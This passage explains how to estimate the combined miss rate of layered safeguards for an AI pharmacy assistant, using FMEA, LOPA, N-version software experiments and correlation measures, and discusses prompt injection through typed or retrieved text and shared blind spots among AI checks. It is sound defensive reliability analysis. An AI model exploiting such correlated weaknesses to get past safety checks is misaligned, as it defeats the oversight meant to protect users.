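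Chance can also make the best control look better than it is, particularly in small tests. Suppose two controls each have a true miss rate of 10%, and the chain tests them on only 50 wrong answers. Each should miss about 5, but results from 2 to 9 would be unremarkable. If the team picks the control with fewer misses, it tends to pick the luckier one. If chance affects the two tests independently, the lower result will average about 3.8 misses, or 7.6%, so the team would expect about 76 wrong answers in 1,000 to get through instead of 100. With 1,000 wrong answers in each test, the lower result would understate the miss rate by only about half a percentage point. A team with a small test set can avoid this bias by choosing the best control on one set of failures and measuring its miss rate on another.

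### What the row no longer shows

The main objection to the best-control rule is that the rating doesn't show how well the controls work together. Suppose the pharmacy chain had started with only the grounding check and then hired the pharmacist. Even if the pharmacist caught every wrong answer that the grounding check missed, the row would keep the same detection rating, based on 100 wrong answers getting through. The chain could later dismiss the pharmacist and switch off the filter, and the rating still wouldn't change, even though the failure can kill a customer.

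If the team follows Omnex's recommendation and writes a ranking beside each control, someone who reads the whole row can still see that there are other controls besides the grounding check. This doesn't help a manager who sorts the worksheet by action priority, because the team determines that priority using the single recorded rating.

A better reply is that the rule usually errs on the safe side. As long as the solo miss rates hold up in use, a team that follows it may do unnecessary work on a row that is already well protected, but it won't accept a dangerous row by counting on protection that doesn't exist. This makes the rule a good default for a team that has only solo test results and doesn't know how its controls overlap.

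But a cautious rating in one row can lead to poor decisions about what to improve. According to the 2009 blog post, a team that wants a lower ranking generally has to improve the planned control. Suppose again that the grounding check is the only control and lets through 100 wrong answers. The chain has money for one of two projects. It can cut the grounding check's miss rate from 10% to 8%, or it can add a cruder check that misses 40% of wrong answers overall but catches half of those the grounding check misses.

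| Project | Wrong answers that reach customers | Wrong answers the best-control rule allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Improve the grounding check | 80 | 80 |
| Add the cruder check | 50 | 100 |

The cruder check would protect 30 more customers than the improved grounding check, but only improving the grounding check could lead to a better detection rating.

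## Multiplying miss rates

The product rule gives a team credit for every check it adds, including the cruder check that the best-control rule ignored. The team multiplies the solo miss rates of its detection controls and uses the result as an estimate of the joint miss rate. For the pharmacy chain's filter, grounding check and pharmacist, the calculation is:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.002

By this estimate, 2 of the 1,000 wrong answers reach customers each year. The calculation excludes refusal training's 25% because the figure of 1,000 already reflects it.

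The best-control rule allowed for 100 wrong answers, fifty times as many, from the same tests. That difference can decide whether anyone works on the row. On the radiotherapy scale that Emert and colleagues reproduce, a detection rating of 2 means 0.2% of failures go undetected. With that rating, even a potentially fatal failure has a low action priority if its occurrence rating is 3 or lower.

### The exact rule and the shortcut

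To work out how many wrong answers reach customers, the team needs to know how well each check performs on the answers that the earlier checks pass on to it. A conditional miss rate is the share that a control misses among the failures that earlier controls have already missed. The chain rule of probability combines these rates exactly:

*J* = *m*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃

Here *J* is the joint miss rate and *m*₁ is the filter's solo miss rate. The conditional miss rate *c*₂ is the grounding check's miss rate on answers that the filter missed, and *c*₃ is the pharmacist's miss rate on answers that both automated checks missed. The product rule replaces *c*₂ and *c*₃ with the solo miss rates *m*₂ and *m*₃.

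The replacement does no harm if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by the others neither more nor less likely. The chain's tests don't show whether this is true, because all three rows of this table fit the results:

| How the misses overlap | Filter misses | Grounding check then misses | Pharmacist then misses | Answers that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
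| Independently | 20% of 1,000 | 10% of 200 | 10% of 20 | 2 |
| As much as possible | 20% of 1,000 | 50% of 200 | 100% of 100 | 100 |
| Not at all | 20% of 1,000 | 0% of 200 | – | 0 |

With only two checks, a single extra number is enough to correct the product. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), gives the formula:

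*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The solo miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The product rule is the special case where *ρ* is zero. For the grounding check and the pharmacist, at 10% each, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. If their misses are uncorrelated, 10 of the 1,000 answers get past both. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to 19, and 0.5 raises it to 55. The product of two small miss rates is so small that even a weak correlation can add more than the product itself.

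The second check is still worth having in these cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the pharmacist would stop 45 of the 100 answers that the grounding check missed, not the 90 that multiplying the miss rates would predict.

Testing three checks in pairs can't establish that all three are independent. Suppose every pair of checks in the chain were independent. The grounding check and the pharmacist would then share 10 misses. All 10 could also be among the filter's 200 misses without changing the results for any pair, so 10 answers could reach customers instead of 2.

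The product rule can also be too cautious when a system is safe only if every layer's guarantee holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of this kind for AI agents such as service robots. One layer checks the user's intent, another the surroundings and another the robot's movements. The paper combines the layers with the chain rule and notes that their separate probabilities are enough to give a lower bound on safety. If each guarantee held 90% of the time, all three would hold together between 70% and 90% of the time. The product is 72.9%, which is close to the worst case, so multiplying makes the system look less safe than it is if the guarantees tend to hold or fail together. Multiplying has the opposite effect on the pharmacy's checks if they tend to miss together, because only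 one of them has to catch an error.

### Multiplying ratings is a different mistake

A miss rate is a proportion, so the product of several miss rates estimates the proportion that all the checks would miss, though the estimate can be wrong. The pharmacy chain could test it by running all three checks on the same 1,000 answers and counting how many got past them all. If the count was 10 rather than about 2, chance would be a poor explanation, and the team should stop treating the misses as independent.

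No such test can make it valid to multiply detection ratings. Ratings of 3, 4 and 6 multiply to 72, and adding a fourth control rated 5 raises the product to 360, as if the extra control had made detection worse.

Few scales define ratings so that dividing by ten gives the miss rate. Multiplying ratings of 3, 4 and 6 as 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072 therefore gives a combined miss rate of about 7% only on a scale where a 3 means 30%, a 4 means 40% and a 6 means 60%. On the radiotherapy scale, reading a rating of 2 as 20% would make the miss rate 100 times too high for one control alone.

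### Why a few mediocre layers look so good

It's hard to build one check that misses only 2 wrong answers in 1,000, and much easier to assemble three with miss rates of 20%, 10% and 10%. Under the product rule, both have the same overall miss rate. Adding another check with a 10% miss rate then counts as cutting the whole stack's miss rate by 90%.

Applied literally, multiplying miss rates lowers the estimate even for a duplicate check. If the chain ran an identical grounding check a second time, the estimate would fall from 2 answers in 1,000 to 0.2, but the second run would catch nothing new unless the check's results vary from run to run.

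Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, reason in much the same way. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) writes that these developers stack checks on an agent's actions "on the assumption that their errors multiply". Yang found one pair of checks whose combined miss rate was close to the product of their separate miss rates, and another pair that missed far more than the product would predict.

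In an extreme example, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

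Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. They call these conditions "failure modes", though they are closer to causes in an FMEA worksheet. They tentatively conclude that many of the conditions are shared, especially among the techniques that are cheapest to use. Their comparison rests on argument rather than measurement, so it doesn't show where the true probability lies between one in ten billion and one in ten. They do infer from it that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails alongside them. The pharmacy chain faced a small version of this choice, between the cruder check and the improved grounding check.

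*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the product rule to an example closer to a real product, an assistant for insurance claims officers. The assistant has four layers of defence: the model's own training and instructions, classifiers on its inputs and outputs, access controls, and a pair of models, one of which reads untrusted documents but cannot act, while the other can act but never sees the documents. The book assigns each layer a chance of stopping each kind of failure, then multiplies the layers' chances of missing it. It states that the figures are illustrative.

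One of these failures is direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the developer's. If the model refuses 60% of these attempts, the input classifier stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%, the share that gets through is:

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06

The result is quite different if the instructions are hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves. The input classifier can't see them, so adding it only reduces the share that gets through from 80% to 76%. The output filter brings it down to 42%, and the two-model arrangement to 4.2%. The grounding check is the example's only effective control for hallucination, the failure closest to the pharmacy's, and reduces it from 30% of test questions to 12%.

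A simulation of 2,000 requests of each kind agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the safeguards' misses are independent, because the simulation uses the same assumed rates as the formula.

Darapaneni and colleagues list three ways independence can fail. Layers built on the same family of models can be fooled by the same input. Classifiers that can't read a language all fail on it, so miss rates measured in English don't apply to a Telugu message written in Latin letters. An attack through the channel between the two models can reduce the arrangement to a single layer. They still call the arithmetic "the right starting point", because it shows which attacks have only one control and which have none.

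That defence holds when only one layer can detect a failure. Every other layer's miss rate is then 1, so the product equals the detecting layer's miss rate whether or not the misses are independent. The independence assumption matters when several layers each stop some occurrences of the same failure, as in the 6% calculation and the pharmacy chain's row.

### Multiplication with conditions attached

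The chemical and oil industries also multiply failure probabilities, using a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA), but they have rules about which safeguards may go into the calculation. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), specialists at a 1997 conference agreed that the method needed a book, which came out in 2001.

The formula in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) starts with the frequency of an initiating event, such as a gauge failure that lets a fuel tank overfill. The analyst multiplies this frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer won't work when needed. A typical value for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1, which reduces the risk by a factor of ten. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the same figure for operators in a well-designed system.

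The pharmacy calculation fits this formula. It multiplies 1,000 wrong answers a year by 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 to get 2 a year. But LOPA allows this multiplication only for layers that meet certain conditions. AIChE's *LOPA* describes a layer of protection as a safeguard that is effective, auditable, and independent of the initiating event and of the other layers' components.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, explains what the tests involve:

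- An effective layer must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm that nobody answers is only part of a layer.
- An independent layer shares no sensor, operator or valve with another layer or with the initiating event. If it does, the analyst must treat it as part of that other layer or event.
- An auditable layer is one that the operating company can keep testing, to confirm that its performance hasn't slipped.

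The report also limits the credit for some layers that pass. An operator's response to an alarm counts for at most a factor of ten if the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, as does automatic protection that doesn't meet the relevant engineering standard. A good test result alone therefore doesn't justify entering a miss rate of one in a thousand.

Analysts who find the independence test too strict may argue that two layers are "sufficiently" independent. They then have to study how each part of a layer can fail, typically using FMEA and similar methods.

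These rules don't guarantee careful work. HSE reviewed early LOPA studies of fuel tanks after Buncefield and found overoptimistic figures for human error, benefits from human tasks counted twice, and no consideration of common-cause equipment failures. Those engineers multiplied figures that they shouldn't have, even with an established method and physical equipment to inspect, and a team working with language models has less to guide it.

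The method is also weaker against someone trying to defeat the safeguards. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) warns that a plant's control and safety systems are no longer independent once analysts consider a cyber attack. Gutfraind and Bier go further and call probabilistic risk analysis impractical for systems built on language models, because analysts must list and quantify every risk and because attackers adapt.

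A single worksheet row needs much less than a full analysis, since the team has already named the failure and may be able to count it. The warning about attackers still matters in some rows. Customers who ask about a maximum dose aren't trying to get a wrong answer, but someone who wants to know a lethal dose can keep rewording the question until a version gets past every check. The team therefore shouldn't multiply miss rates from ordinary questions in the row for lethal doses.

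### Applying the tests to the pharmacy's safeguards

Refusal training fails the independence test because it is part of the model that writes the wrong dose. Under LOPA's rules, it belongs with the initiating event, where the chain already counts it by crediting it under occurrence.

Of the safeguards, the content filter most plausibly counts as a separate layer. If it compares each dose with a fixed list of maximum doses, it uses neither the model nor the retrieved leaflet. It is effective because it withholds the draft, and the chain can audit it by rerunning the 1,000 known wrong answers through it after every update.

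If the filter uses a language model to judge whether a draft looks dangerous, and the grounding check uses the same model, the two checks share their most important component. The simplest version of LOPA would then treat them as one layer, even if they have different names, prompts and places on the architecture diagram.

The grounding check is likely to pass an error that comes from the leaflet itself, whether the leaflet is out of date, as in the earlier example, or the search step retrieved the one for a weaker tablet. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes an engineering standard that forbids a safety system from using a device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The wrong leaflet both causes the error and stops the grounding check from catching it, so the check should get no credit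 in a row with that cause.

The pharmacist's 10% miss rate matches the usual figure for a human operator, but that alone doesn't justify separate credit. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that HSE rejects claims for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor or who has other demands on their time. A pharmacist who compares the draft with the leaflet on the screen is like the operator reading that sensor. A pharmacist who looks up the dose in a separate reference book has a better claim to independence, if the job leaves enough time to do it.

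Once the team has decided which checks share a component, it can treat each group as one layer and multiply only between groups. As the previous section showed, a group can't miss more than its best member does, so the table uses that member's miss rate:

| What the checks share | Calculation | Wrong answers that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 2 |
| The filter and grounding check call the same model | 0.10 × 0.10 | 10 |
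| The grounding check and pharmacist read the same leaflet | 0.20 × 0.10 | 20 |
| Both of the above | 0.10 | 100 |

*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, suggests the more cautious option of crediting only the safeguard most likely to fail when several have a common cause of failure. In the last row, that would be the filter, and the estimate would rise to 200. This caution makes sense if the miss rates come from a generic table. But the chain measured its rates on the actual wrong answers, so no more than 100 can get through as long as those rates hold up in use.

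The estimates of 2, 10 and 20 have no such guarantee. They still depend on the separate groups missing independently, but the LOPA tests can only rule out shared parts. A filter with its own list and a pharmacist with a reference book could both miss the same answer because it is unusually hard to judge.

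## Why safeguards miss the same inputs

Two safeguards can miss many of the same wrong answers even when they have separate models, documents and staff. This happens when some wrong answers are hard for both to catch.

### How an outdated leaflet creates overlap

Suppose the pharmacy chain looks more closely at its 1,000 wrong answers and finds that 100 of them come from an outdated leaflet. The manufacturer has lowered the maximum dose, but the old leaflet is still in the chain's document store, and the model repeats the old maximum. The other 900 have various causes, such as the model misreading a table in a current leaflet.

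Both automated checks often miss errors in answers from the outdated leaflet, but for different reasons. The filter compares each dose with a list of ceilings, which the chain set high to avoid blocking correct answers. The old maximum is only slightly above the new one, so it usually stays under the ceiling. The grounding check usually finds that the leaflet supports the answer. It catches the error only when the search step has also retrieved the current leaflet, which contradicts the old one.

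| Wrong answers | Number | Filter misses | Grounding check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated leaflet | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Other causes | 900 | 120 | 30 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 60 |

Within each group, the misses are independent, and multiplying gives the right result:

- Outdated leaflet: 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 56.
- Other causes: 900 × (120/900) × (30/900) = 4.

If the team multiplies the overall miss rates instead, it gets 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 20. The true number is 60, three times as many.

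The difference arises because the filter changes the mix of answers that reach the grounding check. The filter stops 780 of the 900 answers with other causes but only 20 of the 100 from the outdated leaflet. Answers from the outdated leaflet therefore make up 10% of all wrong answers but 40% of those that get past the filter. The grounding check works as well as before, but this set of answers is harder, so it misses 60 of the 200, or 30%, compared with 10% when the chain tested it alone.

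Statisticians call this conditional independence. Once the team knows which group an answer belongs to, a miss by the filter doesn't change the chance that the grounding check will miss it too. If the team doesn't know the group, a miss by the filter suggests that the answer belongs to the harder one.

A team can partly fix this problem by giving each cause its own row in the FMEA. The product rule is accurate in each of the two rows here, and the results add up to 60. A team that follows the stricter rule from layer of protection analysis would give the grounding check no credit in the row for outdated leaflets, and would count 80 + 4 = 84. But each cause arises less often than the two together, so splitting the row may give both new rows a better occurrence rating even though the product itself hasn't changed.

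### Why separate work isn't enough

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run every version on each input and accept the majority answer. The case for this method, called N-version programming, depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption is unlikely to hold. They imagined a large population of programmers who might have written the program. The difficulty of an input, *θ*, is the share of their programs that would fail on it. If two programs come from this population at random, both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint failure rate:

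E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The mean of the squared difficulty equals the squared mean plus the variance. The product rule gives only the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and can't be negative, so on average the product rule's figure is either right or too low. It is right only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, so the product rule predicts that both will land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, even though neither coin affects the other.

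The effect is much larger for the pharmacy's grounding check, because its miss rate varies far more. Suppose the chain buys a second grounding check from another supplier. It also misses 70% of the answers from the outdated leaflet and one in thirty of the others, and its misses are independent of the existing check's within each group. The mean difficulty is 0.10, so the product rule predicts that 10 of the 1,000 answers will get past both. The mean squared difficulty is:

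(0.10 × 0.70²) + (0.90 × (1/30)²) = 0.049 + 0.001 = 0.05

Both checks therefore miss 50 answers, 10 from the squared mean and 40 from the variance. The second check catches half of what the first one misses, not 90%.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through an example with five possible inputs. The most common input makes up 99% of use, and all the programs handle it correctly. The average program fails on 0.58% of uses, and two programs fail together on 0.37%, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures. Multiplying the failure rates, as the product rule does, gives joint failures on about 0.003% of uses, which is roughly 110 times too low.

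A low failure rate is no evidence that programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, a majority vote needs seventeen programs to reach that level. They had to make up the difficulty values for the inputs because nobody had measured any.

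The model is hard to apply because measuring the difficulty of one input requires many independently built versions of the same program, and few projects have more than two or three. Its result is also an average over all the pairs a team might have built, and a particular pair may overlap more or less than average. The model gives a good reason to distrust the product rule, but the pharmacy chain can't use it to work out how large a correction to make.

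### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of the assumption. Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

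Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, a different set for each, before it entered the experiment. This left 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been tested heavily in earlier work.

The programs were very reliable on their own. Of the 27, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

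Some individual pairs were much further from independence. In one pair, the programmers had studied at universities on opposite sides of the country. The program from Virginia failed on 2,297 of a million inputs, and the one from Irvine failed on 936. The product rule predicts about 2 joint failures, but the two programs had 325.

The faults help explain the overlap. Several students handled only one of the two arrangements in which three points form a straight line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases, but this fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Two programs can contain the same mistake and rarely fail together, so finding a common weakness doesn't show how large the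 overlap is.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the explanation in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to remove the unusual faults, leaving the subtle ones that many programmers share. Something similar could happen with AI safeguards if developers fix the obvious misses in each check before release. Fewer misses would remain, but a larger proportion of them might be common to every check.

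In the experiment, students wrote short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. They argue that the students were a realistic group, and report that the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with the others.

Extra versions can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the same experiment, systems that took a majority vote among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But the systems varied greatly, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

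### Checks with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. This assumption fits two grounding checks of the same design, but it poorly describes a grounding check and a filter, which work in different ways.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input. With *θ*ₐ for one method and *θ*ᵦ for the other, the joint failure rate becomes:

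E[*θ*ₐ*θ*ᵦ] = E[*θ*ₐ] × E[*θ*ᵦ] + Cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, as with the pharmacy's filter and grounding check, where it adds 0.04 to the product of 0.02. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If it is negative, inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and fewer failures get through than the product rule predicts.

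The pharmacy chain could therefore choose a check for where it misses, not just for how often. This table compares four checks that the chain might pair with its grounding check, assuming that the misses are independent within each group:

| Check added | Misses among 100 from outdated leaflet | Misses among 900 others | Misses alone | Product rule predicts | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
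| Existing filter | 80 | 120 | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Second grounding check | 70 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Filter equally good in both groups | 20 | 180 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter with a strict, current dose list | 5 | 195 | 200 | 20 | 10 |

The last filter recognises almost every outdated dose but often fails to read doses in unusual wording, such as "two every three hours". When tested alone, it misses twice as many answers as the second grounding check. Combined with the existing grounding check, however, it lets through only 10 answers, compared with 50 for the second grounding check.

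An experiment on railway signalling software shows that real inspection methods can complement each other in this way. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analysed data from computer science students who looked for faults in two programs. Each program contained eight faults that the researchers had inserted, based on faults from real signalling projects. After exclusions, the data covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how the program behaved.

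The two methods had different weaknesses. Students who read the code missed 70% of the faults involving labels for sections of a train's route, while those who ran tests missed 29%. Of the remaining faults, the code readers missed 33% and the testers missed 55%.

From each method's miss rate on each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that would remain after two inspections:

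| Program | Two code readings | Two rounds of tests | One of each | Product rule for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

Combining the two methods worked better than independence would predict in Program 2 and slightly worse in Program 1, where it was still better than using either method twice. Two methods therefore don't need a negative correlation to be worth combining. Repeating the same method worked worse than independence would predict in both programs, which follows from Eckhardt and Lee's result.

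These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Each student used only one method, so the researchers didn't observe the combinations directly. They assumed that the tester was no more likely to miss any given fault if the code reader had missed it. The study also included only sixteen faults.

The same data show how much it helps to split failures into groups, as the pharmacy chain did with the outdated leaflet. For two code readings across both programs, the product rule predicts that about 18% of faults remain. Separating the faults into the two types raises the estimate to 20.7%, and using the miss rate for each individual fault raises it to 24.4%. Splitting by type corrected less than half of the error because faults of the same type still varied in difficulty. The split worked much better for one code reading and one round of tests, where it gave 18.8%, compared with 18.9% from the individual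 faults.

### Measuring overlap with phi

Once the chain has run both checks on the same answers, it can describe their overlap with a single number. Phi (*φ*) is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether each check misses an answer. It is the correlation *ρ* in the earlier formula for two checks, which rearranges to:

*φ* = (*J* − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

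The formula is an identity, meaning that it holds for any two checks, whatever caused the overlap. The numerator is the covariance between the two outcomes, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. For the pharmacy's filter and grounding check:

*φ* = (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.33

A phi of 0.33 may look modest on a scale that ends at 1, but these two checks can't reach 1. The filter misses 200 answers and the grounding check only 100, so at least 100 of the filter's misses are answers that the grounding check catches. Yang gives the highest possible value, where *p*₁ is the lower of the two miss rates:

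*φ*ₘₐₓ = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

For miss rates of 10% and 20%, the maximum is 0.67. The pharmacy's value is half of that, which matches the counts, because 60 is halfway between the 20 expected if the safeguards missed inputs independently and the 100 that could get through at worst.

The same phi also multiplies joint misses by more when the miss rates are low. At miss rates of 20% and 10%, a phi of 0.33 triples the number of answers that get past both checks. At 2% and 1%, it would raise the number about 24-fold, from 0.2 to nearly 5 in 1,000. The two programs from Virginia and Irvine that failed together 325 times had a phi of only about 0.22, although they had about 150 times as many joint failures as predicted. A team therefore shouldn't apply one pair's phi to another pair, or keep using an old value after changing a filter's threshold.

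The ratio of the observed number to the predicted one is often easier to interpret. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes such a ratio for a model that writes software and another that checks it. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two tend to fail together. For the pharmacy's filter and grounding check, the ratio is 60/20 = 3.

Neither number shows why the safeguards miss the same inputs. Yang notes that independently built components can fail together just because some inputs are difficult. The pharmacy's two checks shared no component, and their phi of 0.33 came entirely from the mix of easy and hard answers.

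### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often have to allow for common causes before they have any joint failures to count. The standard tool is the beta factor (*β*), which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause also makes the other channels fail. For two checks with the same miss rate, a beta of 0.1 means 10% of each check's misses come from a cause that makes both miss.

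Suppose that two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 wrong answers and that beta is 0.1. The common cause accounts for 10 answers, which both checks miss. Each check also misses another 90 for reasons of its own. If those misses are independent, both checks miss about 1,000 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 8 more. The total is about 18, or 1.8%, compared with the 1% that the product rule predicts. As a formula, with *p* for the miss rate of each check:

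*J* ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

More than half of these 18 answers come from the common cause, so reducing each check's other misses has a limited effect. If the team halved those other misses, which number 90 for each check, the total would fall from 18 to 12. If the team instead added a third check with the same 10% miss rate and the same common weakness, the total would fall to about 11, whereas the product rule predicts 1.

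The result depends heavily on beta. About 35 answers get past two checks when beta is 0.3, and about 53 when it is 0.5. A team with no data on overlap can try several values and see whether the detection rating changes. If the rating holds only when beta is below 0.1, the team needs evidence that beta is that low.

The beta factor also assumes that a common cause always defeats both checks, as a power cut would stop two machines on the same supply. But an outdated leaflet only makes each check more likely to miss. A team can still find a beta that gives the right total, such as about 0.47 for the pharmacy's two grounding checks, where 50 answers get past both. But the team needs that count to calculate beta, and once it has the count it doesn't need beta. The method also can't represent checks that complement each other, because even a beta of zero treats their misses as independent.

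### Common causes in AI safeguards

Besides difficulty, AI safeguards can overlap because they depend on the same things. Ghanem lists what different AI roles may have in common, including training data, the model they descend from, prompts, retrieved sources and the specification they work to. Five of these common causes are easy to recognise in a product like the pharmacy assistant:

| Common cause | How both checks miss the same answer | What would help |
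|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both checks call the same language model, which misreads "two every three hours" each time | A fixed rule that calculates the daily total |
| Training data | Two models learned from the same old web pages, so both accept the former maximum dose | A current list of dose limits |
| Policy wording | Both checks have instructions to flag doses above the adult maximum, so both allow an adult dose for a child | Instructions that cover each age group |
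| Retrieved document | Both checks compare the draft with the same outdated leaflet | A check that gets its leaflet from another source |
| Missing context | Neither check receives an earlier message saying that the patient is six years old | A check that receives the whole conversation |

Buying the second check from a different vendor solves only part of this problem. Ghanem argues that different vendors use separate training procedures and sometimes different underlying models, but that their training data typically overlap. The two checks also still share any retrieved document or policy that the customer supplies to both. A fixed rule or a formal proof doesn't have a language model's blind spots, but it helps only with the kinds of error it covers.

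The wording of the policy can be especially hard to test. If the policy is wrong, every check may follow it correctly and still let the failure through. If the chain of safeguards also labels the test set using that policy, it would label those answers as correct, and no miss rate would include them.

A check can also miss an error for the same reason the assistant made it. A model may write a wrong dose because its training makes that dose look likely, and a check based on the same model may accept the dose for that reason. Ghanem's ratio compares how often a check misses errors made by the model that wrote the text with how often it misses errors from another source. If the grounding check missed 10% of the assistant's errors but only 4% of made-up ones, the ratio would be 2.5. Testing on made-up errors would then understate the miss rate, which is another reason to test on real errors,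 as the pharmacy chain does.

Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that AI systems with common origins fail together when they build, defend and test software. The evidence so far covers only pairs of systems. It includes two 2026 preprints that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and, according to Ghanem, found substantial common failures.

Some causes of failure affect many kinds of safeguard, while others affect only one. Dung and Mai make this distinction for AI safety techniques, and consider general failure modes much more concerning than specific ones because a general one can defeat very different techniques at once. In the pharmacy stack, missing context could defeat the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist, while a dose written in words instead of digits might defeat only the filter.

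### Counting the same catch twice

The pharmacy's filter catches 800 wrong answers when the chain tests it alone, and the grounding check catches 900. That makes 1,700 catches for only 1,000 answers, so both checks must catch many of the same ones:

| | Grounding check catches | Grounding check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Filter misses | 140 | 60 | 200 |
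| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Double counting between controls means giving one control credit for cases that another already catches. If the filter acts first, the grounding check should get credit only for the 140 wrong answers it catches that the filter missed. Its other 760 catches would be useful if the filter broke down, but they don't reduce how many wrong answers reach customers while the filter works.

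The product rule allows for some overlap, but it assumes that the grounding check catches the same 90% of the 200 answers the filter misses as it does of all answers. That would add 180 catches, but the actual number is 140. The other 40 catches do occur, but among answers that the filter has already stopped.

A team can find this error only by comparing which answers each check missed. Both solo miss rates are correct, refer to the same 1,000 answers, and belong in the detection column. Counting refusal training under both occurrence and detection is a different error, which a team can find by checking what each miss rate is a share of.

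## Measured overlap between automated safeguards

The figure of 60 wrong answers getting past both the pharmacy's filter and its grounding check is invented. Real figures of this kind are scarce and recent. Three preprints from 2026 (papers released before peer review) report how often automated AI checks fail on the same cases. The overlap ranges from almost none to nearly the maximum possible given how often each check misses on its own.

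### Rules and model judges

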